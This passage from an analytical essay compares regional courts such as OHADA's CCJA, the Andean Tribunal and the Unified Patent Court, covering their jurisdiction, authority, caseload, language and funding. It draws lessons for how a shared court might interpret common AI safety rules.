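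The division would matter for common AI rules if states enacted them as national law. If all twelve passed the same statute on reporting serious incidents, final appeals from Barbados would go to the CCJ in Port of Spain and those from Jamaica to the Privy Council in London, and the two courts could disagree about whether near misses must be reported. The CCJ could settle the meaning for all twelve only if the rule formed part of the regional treaty system. OHADA avoids this problem by requiring members to accept its court, but a state that objects to the court must then stay out of the whole regime. If the Caribbean treaty had required states to accept the CCJ for final appeals, it might have had five members rather than twelve. Europe's Unified Patent Court is also optional, and some EU states remain outside it.

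### Leaving ECOWAS but staying in OHADA

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military rule, left ECOWAS on 29 January 2025. ECOWAS's *Press Statement* (2025) asked authorities in the region to keep recognising the three countries' ECOWAS passports and identity cards, and to keep treating their goods and services as before. In September 2026 the three countries' foreign ministers called the exit irreversible but said they wanted a partnership with ECOWAS with a clear legal basis, according to AfricaLog's *Les ministres de l’AES confirment que la sortie de la Cédéao est* (2026).

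Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all remain in OHADA, whose mid-2026 newsletter lists them among its members. Their nationals have also held posts at its court, the CCJA. OHADA's *The CCJA Welcomes Five Newly Appointed Judges* reports that OHADA's ministers elected a Malian magistrate, Youssouf Fofana, to the court in September 2025 and that he took office on 8 January 2026. Mali had left ECOWAS almost a year before he took office. OHADA's *A New Bureau for the CCJA* reports that the court's judges chose Mathias Niamba of Burkina Faso as first vice-president in December 2025. One of the vice-presidents who stepped down that month was from Niger.

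| Organisation | Main work | Standing of the three states in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS | Trade, free movement, security and human-rights rulings | Left in January 2025 |
| International Criminal Court | Trials of individuals for war crimes and similar offences | Leaving, with effect from June 2027 |
| OHADA | Business law | Members |
| West African Monetary Union | Shared currency and central bank | Members |

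The date for the criminal court comes from UN documents seen by the French news agency AFP and reported in its *Le Burkina Faso, le Mali et le Niger quitteront effectivement la Cour* (2026).

One explanation for this pattern is that narrow, technical regimes survive political breaks. ECOWAS had imposed sanctions on the military governments after their coups, and the criminal court can seek the arrest of officials. OHADA has no say in who governs a country, and a new military government has little reason to object to its rules on company accounts.

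The monetary union fits this explanation badly. A shared currency is neither narrow nor politically neutral. The union also took part in the sanctions, freezing the Malian government's assets at the regional central bank in January 2022 and Niger's in 2023, but neither country left. Conversely, Britain withdrew from the Unified Patent Court in July 2020, after leaving the EU, even though patent law is at least as technical as company law.

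The difficulty of leaving explains these cases better. A state that leaves a monetary union needs a new currency, while Britain left the patent court before it had opened, so its departure interrupted no lawsuits. ECOWAS made leaving easier by asking its members to keep accepting the leavers' passports. Leaving OHADA would fall somewhere between these extremes. Because the Uniform Acts repealed national law on the subjects they cover, a state that left would have to replace it. The state could do so fairly quickly by re-enacting the same texts as national law, but its companies would lose the shared court and any later revisions.

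This is still thin evidence. The three governments coordinated their exits from ECOWAS, so their decisions are closer to one event than three. They left less than two years ago, and they could still leave OHADA, whose treaty allows a member to withdraw on a year's notice. Members would also have less reason to stay in an AI regime. If its inspectors could examine or shut down systems used by the police or the army, a government would have a motive to leave that OHADA doesn't give it. A country can also manage without AI safety rules until something goes wrong, whereas it cannot function for long without company law.

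### Who uses the Uniform Acts

Much business in OHADA's member states is informal, meaning that governments do not register it. The estimates in Dickerson's article all date from 2012 or earlier. They put the informal economy at 40% to 60% of the sub-Saharan total, compared with 30% worldwide. A 2006 study attributed about half of Cameroon's output to informal business, and the World Bank estimated that it employed 70% of the country's urban workers outside farming in 2010. These figures are rough, partly because some researchers count only activity missing from official GDP and others count all unregistered business.

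Informal businesses are not always small. Dickerson mentions one in Cameroon that reputedly shipped five containers of goods a week from the country's largest market.

When a customer doesn't pay, an informal trader is likely to try to recover the money directly, ask the police to frighten the debtor, or go to a customary court. The ordinary trial court is often far away, and the trader can lose several days' work because its timetable is unreliable. Customary judges have no legal training and are unlikely to apply a Uniform Act. In Cameroon, a trader could in theory appeal from a customary court to the court of appeal and then to the CCJA. In 2014, CCJA officials told Dickerson in writing that they had never received a case that began in a customary court anywhere in OHADA.

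She found no appreciable evidence that the court had authority in the informal economy. Her detailed research was in Cameroon, so she partly inferred her conclusion about the other sixteen members from the size of their informal economies. She contrasts this with richer countries, where people who work informally tend to know what the law requires even if they ignore it.

Local custom can matter more than the Uniform Acts among registered businesses too. Dickerson tells of a Cameroonian businessman who retired and asked his nephew to run his company. The nephew and his wife used the company's assets to start another business in their own names, which did very well. Under the company-law act, the nephew had misused another person's property, but the uncle was delighted because the family had become richer. He never sued, and Dickerson thinks he would not have understood a judgment against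 his nephew.

OHADA's drafters have tried to bring small traders into the system, notably with the *entreprenant*, a simpler legal status introduced in the 2010 revision of general commercial law. Reaching small businesses would be less of a problem for rules that apply only to AI developers, which are registered companies with lawyers, but it would become one again if the rules also placed duties on every shop or clinic that uses an AI system.

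Use of the shared court, the CCJA, also varies widely between countries. It received 1,172 cases between starting work in 1997 and the end of June 2012. Half of them, 588, came from courts in Côte d'Ivoire, where the CCJA sits. Another 159 came from Cameroon, 84 from Senegal, and 341 from the other thirteen then-member states. The numbers partly reflect the size of each economy, but also the cost of appealing from a distance, particularly because the court's rules once required an appellant to be domiciled in Côte d'Ivoire, a requirement OHADA has since dropped.

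### Arbitration outside the shared court

Companies can avoid national courts by agreeing to arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide the dispute and the loser can challenge the award only on limited grounds. The CCJA has its own arbitration centre, and OHADA's founders hoped that foreign investors would use it. Dickerson cites a 2010 article by Gaston Kenfack Douajni which noted that the centre had less influence than local private ones. That brief remark describes the situation sixteen years ago, so it cannot establish what companies prefer now.

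OHADA reports that fewer than 5% of the centre's awards are annulled. This should reassure a company that has already chosen the centre, but it doesn't show how many companies choose it. OHADA's changes to the centre may be better evidence of what put companies off. The court's judges used to help administer arbitrations, even though the same court could later hear a challenge to the award. OHADA has ended that practice and moved the centre out of the court's building.

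Arbitrators at a private centre in Dakar or Douala may apply OHADA's Uniform Acts to a contract, and OHADA's arbitration act governs proceedings held in any member state. A company that picks such a centre therefore hasn't necessarily rejected OHADA law. A clause that sends disputes to Paris under French law is a much clearer rejection. When arbitrators apply OHADA law, their awards are usually confidential, so other companies cannot learn from them how to interpret that law.

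### The effect on investment and growth

According to OHADA's newsletter, common business law has made the region more attractive to investors, as the founders hoped, but the newsletter gives no estimate of the effect. Bashi Rudahindwa wrote in 2018 that nobody had provided empirical evidence of the Uniform Acts' impact on transaction costs, such as the cost of checking a partner's legal position or enforcing a contract. He was especially doubtful about their effect on small local firms that don't know the acts well. The lack of evidence doesn't rule out that the acts have helped.

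An economist could try to measure the effect by comparing changes inside and outside OHADA. Suppose investment rose from 16% to 21% of output in member states after the acts took effect, and from 16% to 19% in similar African countries that never joined. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two changes:

(21 − 16) − (19 − 16) = 2 percentage points

This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if investment in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without OHADA. That is hard to believe here. In January 1994, three months after the treaty was signed, the governments of the franc zone halved the CFA franc's value against the French franc, and the Comoros devalued its currency by a third. The devaluations affected all fourteen signatories. The same year, most of them signed treaties creating new economic unions in West and Central Africa. In a simple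 comparison, the effects of these changes would look like effects of OHADA.

Starting the comparison in 1998, when the first acts took effect, would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a devaluation can influence investment for years. Debt relief and civil wars then affected some members much more than others. Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which joined later, offer a separate test because they had their own currencies. But the Congolese economy depends heavily on mining, so copper prices could easily explain a change in investment after 2012.

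Revisions of the acts are no easier to study. Each one takes effect in every member state on the same day, which is the main attraction of uniform law for companies but leaves no member under the old rules for comparison. Researchers could instead compare firms within a country. For example, if the 2010 revision of the secured-loans law made it easier to borrow against equipment and inventory, lending should have grown most for firms that own a lot of both.

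The size of the informal economy also limits how much the acts can be expected to raise total output. If half of a country's output is informal and the acts raise only the formal half, by 2%, total output rises by 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a good harvest.

The West African banking law may be easier to evaluate because the monetary union's members have enacted it so unevenly. Economists can compare banks that share a currency and a central bank but work under different versions of the law.

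## Shared courts and their relations with national courts

National courts can read the same words differently even when they are trying to agree. More than ninety states have joined the United Nations sales convention of 1980, usually called the CISG, which applies to many sales of goods between businesses in different countries. Article 7 requires judges to take into account the need to apply the convention uniformly, but there is no shared court above the national ones to settle disagreements between them.

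One such disagreement is over how soon a buyer must report faulty goods. Under Article 39, a buyer loses the right to rely on a fault unless it notifies the seller "within a reasonable time" after it discovered the fault or should have discovered it. In 1998 Austria's Supreme Court set a guideline of about fourteen days in total for examining the goods and giving notice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has treated about a month as normal for the notice alone. If nothing about the goods is unusual, a buyer that complains on the twenty-fifth day after delivery would therefore probably lose in Austria and win in Germany. In 2004 a private council of sales-law scholars rejected fixed periods of either length, but courts do not have to follow its opinion.

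Businesses can tolerate this because they can write their own deadline into the contract, but AI developers could not do the same with a reporting duty. OHADA's rules on commercial sales borrow heavily from the CISG, but OHADA also has a shared court, the CCJA, to interpret them.

### Three routes to a shared court

Suppose a bakery in Lomé, Togo, buys an industrial oven from a dealer in Dakar for 20 million CFA francs, or about €30,000. The oven overheats at full capacity. The bakery doesn't notice until the fourth week, when it first fills every shelf, and it complains in the fifth. Suppose also that a common sales statute gives buyers "a reasonable time" to complain.

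In a final-appeal system like OHADA's, the trial court in Lomé rejects the claim as too late, and the court of appeal there agrees. The bakery then appeals to the CCJA in Abidjan, bypassing Togo's Supreme Court. If the CCJA decides that the time limit ran only from the fourth week, it quashes the decision. It then decides from the evidence whether the oven was faulty and who owes what. Its judgment has the same force as one from a Togolese court.

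With a preliminary reference, the case starts in the same trial court, but the judge pauses it and asks the shared court when the "reasonable time" begins. The shared court might answer that it begins when a careful buyer would have noticed the fault. The judge in Lomé then decides when a careful baker would have noticed. If the judge thinks the bakery should have tested the oven at full load in the first week, the bakery loses, even though the shared court gave the answer the bakery wanted. The bakery can still appeal within Togo.

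In both the EU and the Andean Community, a lower court may refer a question to the shared court, and a court of last instance normally must. The EU's court has long exempted courts of last instance from referring questions it has already answered. The Andean Tribunal accepted this exception only on 13 March 2023, according to *Acto Aclarado*, its guide for judges (García Rodríguez and Santos Pérez, 2024). Before then, courts of last instance had to pause a case and refer the question even when the answer was already known. A national judge can now apply a published interpretation instead, provided the judgment identifies it precisely. The judge must still refer the case if the Tribunal has never interpreted one of the relevant rules, or if the judge wants the Tribunal to refine or change an earlier interpretation.

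The Andean version is more permissive than the EU's in other ways. Since a 1996 reform, the Tribunal has been able to discuss the facts of a case when its interpretation depends on them. It has also read "national judge" to include administrative bodies and arbitrators, as Sasaki Otani explains. Under a similar rule, an AI regulator could ask a shared court whether a near miss counts as a "serious incident" before fining anyone.

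The East African Court and the ECOWAS Court mainly hear direct actions, in which a person sues a government or a regional institution without waiting for a national case. Neither court would hear the bakery's claim against the dealer. But if the Togolese police seized the oven unlawfully, the bakery could sue Togo in the ECOWAS Court for violating its right to property, without going through Togo's courts first. In East Africa, a resident can challenge a member state's regulation as a breach of the Community treaty, but has only two months to do so. Direct actions are useful for challenging governments, but they do much less to keep a business statute uniform, since most disputes under such a statute are between private companies.

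OHADA also has something close to a preliminary reference, because national judges can ask the CCJA for an advisory opinion during a case, but they have hardly used it. Issa-Sayegh (2008), in *Le bilan jurisprudentiel du droit uniforme OHADA*, counted only one opinion requested by a national court, for a judge in Libreville in 1999. He found the courts' lack of interest hard to understand, given how many questions the Uniform Acts had raised.

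### Deciding the merits, including national law

When a French-style supreme court finds a legal error, it usually sends the case to another court of appeal, which hears the dispute again. The CCJA instead decides the case itself, so the parties avoid another round of appeals and no national court can repeat the error.

The treaty does not list the grounds on which a party can appeal to the CCJA. In practice, the court has used grounds that the member states' national laws share, such as a lower court failing to give reasons or exceeding its powers.

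Disputes that mix OHADA law with national law are harder, and they are very common. The bakery's case might depend on whether the employee who signed the order had the authority to sign it, or whether the lawyer filed the claim correctly under Togolese procedure. The CCJA answers such questions because it cannot decide who wins without doing so.

Issa-Sayegh describes two examples from 2006. In the first, the Court of Appeal in Abidjan had allowed a rent review under an Ivorian statute, although the lease ruled out any review before its seventh year. The CCJA quashed the decision as self-contradictory. It then decided for itself whether the appeal complied with Ivorian procedure, whether the lease was valid and whether the landlord could ask for more rent. In the second, from Mali, the CCJA quashed a judgment because the appeal judges had considered a lawyer's letter that arrived after the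 hearing closed, which Mali's code of procedure forbids.

He admits that this practice conflicts with Article 14 of the treaty, which gives the court the task of interpreting OHADA law. But he sees no workable alternative, because the CCJA would otherwise have to pause each case and send the national questions back to a national court. Under this practice, the CCJA and a country's supreme court may interpret the same national statute differently. An AI statute would produce many cases that mix common and national law. After an accident with a medical chatbot, for example, the duty to report might come from the common text and the patient's right to compensation from national law.

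### Supreme courts that kept their cases

If a party brings an appeal about a Uniform Act to a national supreme court, that court must pass it on to the CCJA. By June 2008 supreme courts had done this 228 times, accounting for a third of all the appeals the CCJA had received. Supreme courts therefore often followed the rule, but there were some notable refusals.

The best-known case is a ruling of Niger's Supreme Court on 16 August 2001. Some investors had subscribed to new shares in an insurance company, SNAR-Leyma, whose managers refused to recognise them as shareholders. The Court of Appeal in Niamey recognised them and granted their request for a temporary administrator to call a general meeting. SNAR-Leyma appealed. OHADA's company-law act was clearly relevant, but the Supreme Court kept the case on the ground that the appeal rested mainly on the civil code and a regional insurance code.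 It then ruled for the company, holding that judges in an urgent procedure should not have decided who owned the shares.

This "preponderance" test has some appeal because it sends a dispute to the court that knows most of the relevant law. But it is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which gives the CCJA jurisdiction over appeals in cases that raise questions about the application of a Uniform Act and sets no minimum share for those questions. The test also lets each national supreme court decide the limits of its own jurisdiction. With seventeen supreme courts making that decision, the same kind of dispute could go to the CCJA in Abidjan from one country and stay in the national supreme court in another.

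The judges in Niamey also argued that the CCJA's jurisdiction was not exclusive. They relied on Article 18, which lets a party complain to the CCJA within two months if a national supreme court has wrongly kept a case. This argument is weak, because a remedy against courts that exceed their powers does not give them those powers. Article 18 does leave a gap, though, because only a party that objected to the supreme court's jurisdiction can use it. If neither party objects, nobody can take the case to the CCJA.

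That seems to have happened fairly often in Côte d'Ivoire. Issa-Sayegh lists eleven rulings between 2000 and 2005 in which the Ivorian Supreme Court decided matters that he thought belonged to the CCJA, and he attributes them to parties who, deliberately or not, let the court decide. Two of them, both on commercial leases, conflict. In April 2000 the court held that the judge for urgent matters could not end a lease, because the Uniform Act required a *jugement* and that judge issues only orders. In March 2001 it enforced a lease clause that gave the same kind of judge this power.

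The CCJA settled the point in a June 2003 opinion for Senegal, holding that *jugement* meant any court decision and that each state's own law determined which judge was competent. Courts in several countries followed the opinion, but two trial courts in Cameroon did not in 2004 and 2005. Dickerson thinks they probably couldn't get a copy of the opinion. The Ivorian Supreme Court did not always defy the CCJA either, and gave up an arbitration case to it in December 2002.

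In June 2006 an association of supreme courts from French-speaking Africa resisted openly, asking for final appeals on OHADA law to return to national courts. The 2008 revision of the treaty left those appeals with the CCJA. Issa-Sayegh expected the conflict to get worse, particularly if OHADA adopted a contract law act that covered ordinary civil contracts as well as business ones. He argued that no compromise was possible, because the law's predictability depends on the CCJA's exclusive jurisdiction.

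OHADA never adopted the contract act, and the conflict seems to have eased. Dickerson wrote in 2016 that national supreme courts reportedly kept OHADA cases less often and forwarded them instead, although some litigants still went to the national court first. Dickerson was relaying reports, which are fairly weak evidence, and the gap in Article 18 means that a national court can keep a case without the OHADA court in Abidjan learning of it.

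### Measuring a court's authority

A treaty can make a court's rulings final, but people may still ignore them or never bring the court a case. In *How Context Shapes the Authority of International Courts*, Alter, Helfer and Madsen (2016) measure a court's authority by whether people both recognise a ruling as binding and take a meaningful step towards carrying it out. Praise alone doesn't count, and neither does conduct that happens to match the ruling.

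A court that nobody uses or obeys has no authority in practice, even if its treaty grants it authority. One scale classifies a court's authority in practice as narrow, intermediate or extensive. The intermediate level also includes the officials and judges who apply the rules, and the extensive level can reach beyond lawyers to whole industries.

Courts don't have to reach these levels in order. When the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the United Kingdom on prisoners' voting, the United Kingdom refused to comply, but the ruling influenced Ireland, which was not a party to the case, to change its own law.

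The threshold for a "meaningful step" is low. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of fifty-one Mexicans on death row. President Bush told state courts to comply, but the US Supreme Court later held that he had no power to do so, and most of the prisoners did not get the review. Alter and colleagues still count Bush's order as recognition of the International Court's authority, so a court can receive a rating on their scale despite considerable disobedience.

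Dickerson applied the scale to the CCJA. She thinks it probably has narrow authority among registered businesses, mainly because they keep paying to appeal to it and there is little evidence to the contrary. She has more direct evidence of intermediate authority, because people who had no part in the *Époux Karnib* case of 2001 treated the ruling as law, even though many of them disliked it. In that case, the CCJA refused to let a debtor suspend enforcement of a provisional order. Lawyers protested that a creditor could now collect the money and disappear before the debtor won on appeal. National judges applied the ruling strictly in a different debtor's case. In 2003 that debtor asked the CCJA to read *Karnib* narrowly, and the court limited it to cases in which enforcement had begun.

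Dickerson found only hints that the CCJA has extensive authority, partly because even senior judges had trouble finding its decisions. Alter and colleagues cite her as evidence that the court has intermediate authority among some firms, but they also suggest that it may have extensive authority without narrow or intermediate authority. Her evidence does not support the second suggestion.

The table's ratings come from these two articles and are ten years old, so they may be out of date for the younger courts.

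| Court | Audience or subject | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| CCJA | Registered businesses and their lawyers | Probably narrow, some intermediate |
| CCJA | Informal traders | No appreciable evidence of any |
| Andean Tribunal | Intellectual property | Extensive |
| Andean Tribunal | Other subjects | Narrow at best |
| East African Court | Businesses and traders | None |
| Caribbean Court of Justice | Regional treaty, early rulings | Narrow |
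| Court of Justice of the EU | Most subjects in its jurisdiction | Extensive |

### The Andean Tribunal and intellectual property

The Andean Tribunal is unusually informative because its authority varies from almost none to extensive depending on the subject, while its member states, judges and procedures stay the same. Helfer, Alter and Guerzovich coded all its published rulings and interviewed more than forty judges, officials and lawyers. In *Islands of Effective International Adjudication*, they report that 1,303 of the 1,338 preliminary rulings it had given by the end of 2007 concerned intellectual property, mostly trademarks.

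In a typical case, a Peruvian drinks company might apply to register a brand name in Colombia, and a local rival might object that the name is too similar to its own. If the Colombian agency rejects the application under the common Andean rules, the company can challenge the decision before Colombia's highest administrative court. That court asks the Tribunal in Quito how to compare the two names and then decides the case. About 96% of the preliminary rulings arose from challenges to an agency's decision on registration.

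Most of the agencies were created in the 1990s. Peru and Colombia set up theirs in 1992, and international lenders paid for training and equipment. Peru's agency covered most of its budget from fees and fines, which gave it some protection from politicians. Because every agency applied the same Andean rules, their staff began to call one another about difficult applications. The Andean secretariat also consulted the agencies when it revised the rules in the late 1990s, so they were enforcing rules they had helped to write.

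National supreme courts resisted here too. At first they didn't refer cases, and some judges feared a loss of sovereignty. Trademark lawyers lobbied the judges in person and, when that failed, filed complaints with the Andean secretariat. Peru's Supreme Court began to refer cases only in 2005, after the secretariat had twice found Peru in breach. Most of the resistance ended once judges saw that they would still decide the cases themselves. Bolivia and Venezuela remained exceptions and made three references between them in twenty years. The CCJA can't offer supreme courts the same reassurance, because a final appeal to Abidjan takes the decision away from them.

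The pattern of references may have been slow to change. The Tribunal de Justicia de la Comunidad Andina's *Autos de acto aclarado* (2024) includes orders on trademarks and copyright from November 2024, and one on how to classify goods for customs.

### Technical subjects and political ones

Shared courts may do best with technical, non-political subjects. Governments care less about losing a trademark case than about losing an election case, and specialists in different countries can often agree on what a rule means. The CCJA's work on debt recovery and leases and the Andean Tribunal's success with trademarks both fit this pattern.

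But customs classification is at least as technical as trademark law, and the Andean Tribunal has had little influence there. The East African Court is even stronger evidence against the claim. Its founders expected businesses to be among its main users, and regional trade rules are dry and technical. Yet the legal scholar James Gathii, whose work Alter and colleagues summarise, found that the court had no authority among businesses. The business people he interviewed saw governments routinely break the trade rules and did not think the court could help. Meanwhile, Europe's human rights court has extensive authority over subjects that matter a great deal to governments.

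Politics also affected intellectual property. The United States and its drug companies pressed Andean governments to grant stronger patents than the common rules allowed, and some governments gave in. Local makers of generic medicines challenged these concessions, and the Tribunal ruled in their favour. Helfer and colleagues credit the national agencies with making compliance possible.

They offer three reasons why the Tribunal's success did not spread to tariffs, customs and taxes. First, the rules on those subjects were vaguer and had more loopholes, because Andean governments traded mostly with countries outside the region and were never very committed to integration. Second, the Tribunal read the rules narrowly, which gave companies little reason to sue. Third, and in their view perhaps most important, no group of professionals had a stake in seeing those rules obeyed, whereas trademark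 lawyers and agency staff had built their careers on the intellectual property rules.

This explanation fits the cases better than technicality does, although the two overlap because technical subjects tend to produce specialists. It would also account for the CCJA, which banks and commercial lawyers use regularly. But it was developed mainly from one court, and the three reasons are hard to separate because precise rules attract specialists, who then ask for more precise rules.

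The design of national AI regulators may therefore matter as much as the design of the shared court. If an AI office approved systems or licensed auditors, developers could challenge its decisions, much as applicants can challenge those of a trademark agency. But trademark agencies handle thousands of applications a year, while only a few dozen companies build the most capable AI models. A shared AI court could take a long time to get enough cases for a body of specialists to develop around it, unless the rules also covered the much larger number of firms that use those models in their own products.

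## Judicial capacity: caseload, expertise, language and money

A shared court can also get more cases than it can handle. It needs enough competent judges to decide them within a reasonable time and in a language the parties can use. It needs money from member governments, which often pay late.

### The caseload of OHADA's court

The CCJA fell behind early. Of the 1,172 cases it had received by the end of June 2012, it had decided only 563, according to figures that Dickerson cites. Its clearance rate was therefore:

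563 / 1,172 ≈ 0.48

Of the 563 decisions, 78 were orders, which the court typically issues in urgent matters and often only as temporary measures. Another 609 cases had no decision, although the parties may have settled or withdrawn some of them.

New cases also began to arrive faster. Issa-Sayegh's count for June 2008 implies that the court had received about 690 appeals by then, or roughly 60 a year. It received around 480 over the next four years, or 120 a year. The two counts may use different definitions, but the court was clearly getting busier while it still had a backlog.

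Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon and Senegal accounted for 71% of the CCJA's cases up to mid-2012, so the court's workload depends much more on how often lawyers in these three countries appeal than on the number of member states. If Burundi joins, it would probably add few cases at first.

The court averaged about 37 decisions a year up to 2012 and now handles far more cases. According to OHADA's *Compte-rendu de la réunion de rentrée judiciaire* (2024), chief registrar Acka Assiéhué told staff in October 2024 that the court had handled 322 cases from January to September, up 13% from 284 in the same months of 2023. (He also gave a "completion rate" of 103%, which does not follow from these counts.) At the same pace, the court would have handled about 430 cases in the full year, and in mid-2026 OHADA put the annual figure at 400 to 500. "Handled" may include cases closed without a judgment, but that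 could hardly explain a tenfold increase.

The court's backlog can grow even when its output is high. If it handles 430 cases in a year but receives 500 new ones, the backlog grows by 70. The counts for 2024 and 2026 leave out new cases, so they don't show whether the backlog grew or shrank.

They also don't show how long an appeal takes, which matters most to a company waiting for its money. A rough way to estimate this is to divide the number of pending cases by the number the court decides each year. The ECOWAS Court had 112 pending cases at the end of July 2025, according to The Conclave's *ECOWAS Court highlights judicial outlook, reinforces commitment to regional justice* (2025). It had given 42 judgments and three rulings in the previous seven months, equivalent to about 77 a year:

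112 / 77 ≈ 1.5 years

This assumes that the court keeps up its pace and that each judgment or ruling ends a case. The ECOWAS Court received only 34 new cases in those seven months, so its backlog was probably shrinking.

The CCJA evidently collects the numbers for a similar estimate. At the opening of its 2026–27 judicial year, the chief registrar reported on cases registered, decisions, orders and advisory opinions, according to the news summary beside Komoin's *Organisation judiciaire de la Côte d'Ivoire*. Publishing the number of pending cases and average case durations every year would cost little and would help companies judge whether an appeal is worth the wait.

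Côte d'Ivoire's Court of Cassation gave 2,218 decisions in the 2025–26 judicial year, according to Abidjan.net's *Côte d'Ivoire : la Cour de Cassation a rendu 2218 decisions*. That is about five times the CCJA's annual output for seventeen countries, although the Ivorian court also hears many kinds of case unrelated to business. MLex's *EU courts saw rise in new cases in 2025, pending cases fell* reports that the two EU courts in Luxembourg received 1,878 new cases in 2025, up from 1,706 in 2024, yet their pending cases fell. Shared courts can evidently cope with growing demand, though these two have around eighty judges between them.

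### Judges, staff and technical expertise

The CCJA had 42 officials in October 2024, including three newly recruited legal assistants. The officials came from every member state except Comoros and Gabon. The head of administration said all departments were short of staff and office space.

OHADA's ministers elect the judges, who serve a single term of seven years. A judge who cannot seek another term has less reason to please governments but must leave just when experience is most useful. Turnover has recently been high, with eight seats coming up for election within a year in a court that must have at least nine judges. Ministers elected five judges in September 2025, and five others had left or were leaving when the new judges took their oaths in January. In July 2026 the ministers elected two more judges and left a third seat vacant, according to OHADA (2026).

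Six of the seven new judges are magistrates, and the seventh is a law professor and practising lawyer. These backgrounds suit a court that deals mostly with debt recovery, leases and company law, but they would not prepare the judges well to decide whether a developer had tested an AI model properly. The answer may depend on statistics or software engineering that none of them has studied.

The Unified Patent Court is a better test of whether a shared court can handle technical evidence, because it has engineers and scientists on the bench. Before it opened, it appointed 85 judges, 51 of them technically qualified. The technically qualified judges need a university degree and proven expertise in a field of technology, and must also know civil law and procedure in patent cases.

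Three legally qualified judges would hear a dispute over a battery patent in the court's Munich division. If the defendant argues that the patent is invalid because an older battery already used the same chemistry, the panel can ask for a fourth judge who knows that field. On appeal in Luxembourg, two technically qualified judges normally sit with three legally qualified ones.

A judge with a chemistry degree can notice that an experiment doesn't support a company's claim, even if the other side's lawyers have missed it. The panel also depends less on the parties' hired experts. But lawyers can't cross-examine a judge as they can an expert witness. If a technical judge relies on something that is no longer true, the parties may not find out until they read the judgment, if they find out at all. This risk would be larger for AI than for most patents, since knowledge about testing AI models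 goes out of date quickly.

Conflicts of interest are another difficulty. Many of the technical judges sit part-time and also work as patent attorneys, which the court's founding agreement allows if they stay out of cases where they have a conflict. Europe has thousands of patent attorneys in many fields, so the court can usually find a replacement. An AI court would have a much smaller pool, because many of the people who know how to test the most capable models work for the few companies that build them.

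The patent court has had enough work to keep its specialists busy. By its own count, which treats counterclaims as separate cases, its first-instance divisions received more than 600 cases in the nineteen months to the end of 2024. About three quarters of the infringement suits went to four divisions in Germany, much as three countries supply most of the CCJA's appeals. The patent court's rules set a target of one year for reaching a final hearing at first instance. It is too early to tell whether its technical judges make better decisions, but eighteen states have agreed to share them, and few of those states could keep a specialist in every technology busy on their own.

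### French at the CCJA and English at the patent court

OHADA's working languages are French, English, Spanish and Portuguese. Under its treaty, the French text prevails if the translations differ. According to Dickerson, every appeal that OHADA's court had received as of March 2014 was in French, though English had become a working language four years earlier.

The Court of Appeal in Cameroon's English-speaking South-West Region once sent the CCJA a question in English about OHADA law. The CCJA sent it back and asked for a French translation, which its president also asked OHADA's training school to provide. Although English is one of OHADA's working languages, the CCJA had no translation service of its own ready.

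The record of French-only appeals doesn't prove that nobody needed the other languages. A company whose lawyers work in English may settle for less, or give up, because an appeal would require a French-speaking lawyer and a translation of the whole file. These cases never reach the court, so its figures don't include them.

Since then OHADA has translated its statutes and started diploma courses in English. A statute needs translating again only when ministers revise it, but the CCJA keeps issuing judgments. If it issues 400 a year and each is ten pages long, translating them into the other three languages would produce 12,000 pages a year. A court with 42 officials would have to use outside translators or translate only its most important judgments.

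At the Unified Patent Court, each local division can use an official language of its host country, and most also accept English. The central division, which hears many of the suits to revoke patents, uses the language of the patent, which is English, French or German. Companies have increasingly chosen English, which overtook German in 2024 as the most common language at first instance. They can do so partly because patent attorneys and their clients already use English in much of their technical work.

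Spain objected to the special status of English, French and German in the European patent system, challenged the rules before the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2015. Spain, Poland and Croatia have never signed the patent court agreement. Cyprus, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Ireland and Slovakia have signed but not ratified it. Their reasons differ, and Ireland needs a referendum to ratify.

A shared AI court would face the same choice of language, because many developers write their technical records in English. Working in English would save translation costs and make expert judges easier to find, but it would give some states a reason to stay out. If the court worked only in French, it would have to translate thousands of pages of test results for its judges.

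### Training national judges

Most disputes under the Uniform Acts never reach the CCJA in Abidjan, so a well-trained judge in Bangui or Niamey may matter more to an ordinary company than a larger CCJA.

OHADA's treaty set up a training school, ERSUMA, in Porto-Novo, Benin. Dickerson describes its approach as training the trainers, so that a judge who takes a course can teach colleagues at home. The school also runs short courses and longer diplomas, and its catalogue gives enrolment details for 2026–27 (ERSUMA, 2026). Its master's-level diploma in procedure concentrates on enforcing judgments, according to *Commencement of the academic year for the second batch* (2025). Some students present their final work online, which helps those who cannot afford repeated trips to Benin.

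OHADA says that hundreds of professionals train at the school each year, including judges, court officers, company lawyers, tax specialists and accountants. Even 500 a year would average only about 30 per member state, and not all of them would be judges. The school can therefore reach most courts only if its former students teach others. A count of those who do would be more informative than the number who attend.

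Training can also come late. On 15 May 2026, OHADA's legal staff held a seminar for judges in Yaoundé, at the request of the Cameroonian authorities, on the revised debt-recovery act that ministers had adopted thirty-one months earlier, in October 2023. Some of the judges had no doubt already read the new text or taken another course, but others may have been deciding cases without knowing its new rules on seizing property. Appeals also cause problems. In May 2025, OHADA's training school ran a session in Abidjan on how to keep appeals to the CCJA from being rejected as inadmissible, so lawyers were presumably still losing appeals over procedural mistakes almost thirty years after the court's creation.

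Some of the difficulty came from the court's own procedures. Wambo, who was a legal officer there, writes in *Bref aperçu du règlement de procédure* that OHADA revised its procedural rules in 2014 partly because of complaints about the court. The original rules had been in use for seventeen years.

A delay of two or three years in training judges is tolerable for a debt-recovery statute that changes once in a generation, but it would not be for an AI statute with technical annexes that a committee updates every year. Judges could, for example, take a short course before each update takes effect, or national courts could send AI cases to a few specialised judges. Togo or Gabon might need only two or three such judges, and the school could train all of them together.

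### Late payments and the CCJA

OHADA depends on contributions from its member states, and some have not paid in full. In February 2024 its Permanent Secretary, Mbaye, told a ministers' meeting that arrears had become a bottleneck and that he hoped for full payment, according to SenePlus' *L'OHADA RECLAME SES ARRIERES DE COTISATIONS* (2024). Senegal's finance minister promised a special session of finance ministers that year to address the arrears.

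Finance ministers discussed OHADA's funding again in Lomé on 8 May 2026. Experts from the member states had first spent three days reviewing its finances, the formula for dividing contributions and a study of other sources of income. The ministers adopted a resolution containing what OHADA's *New Measures and Strategic Directions for the Organisation’s Funding* (2026) calls corrective measures.

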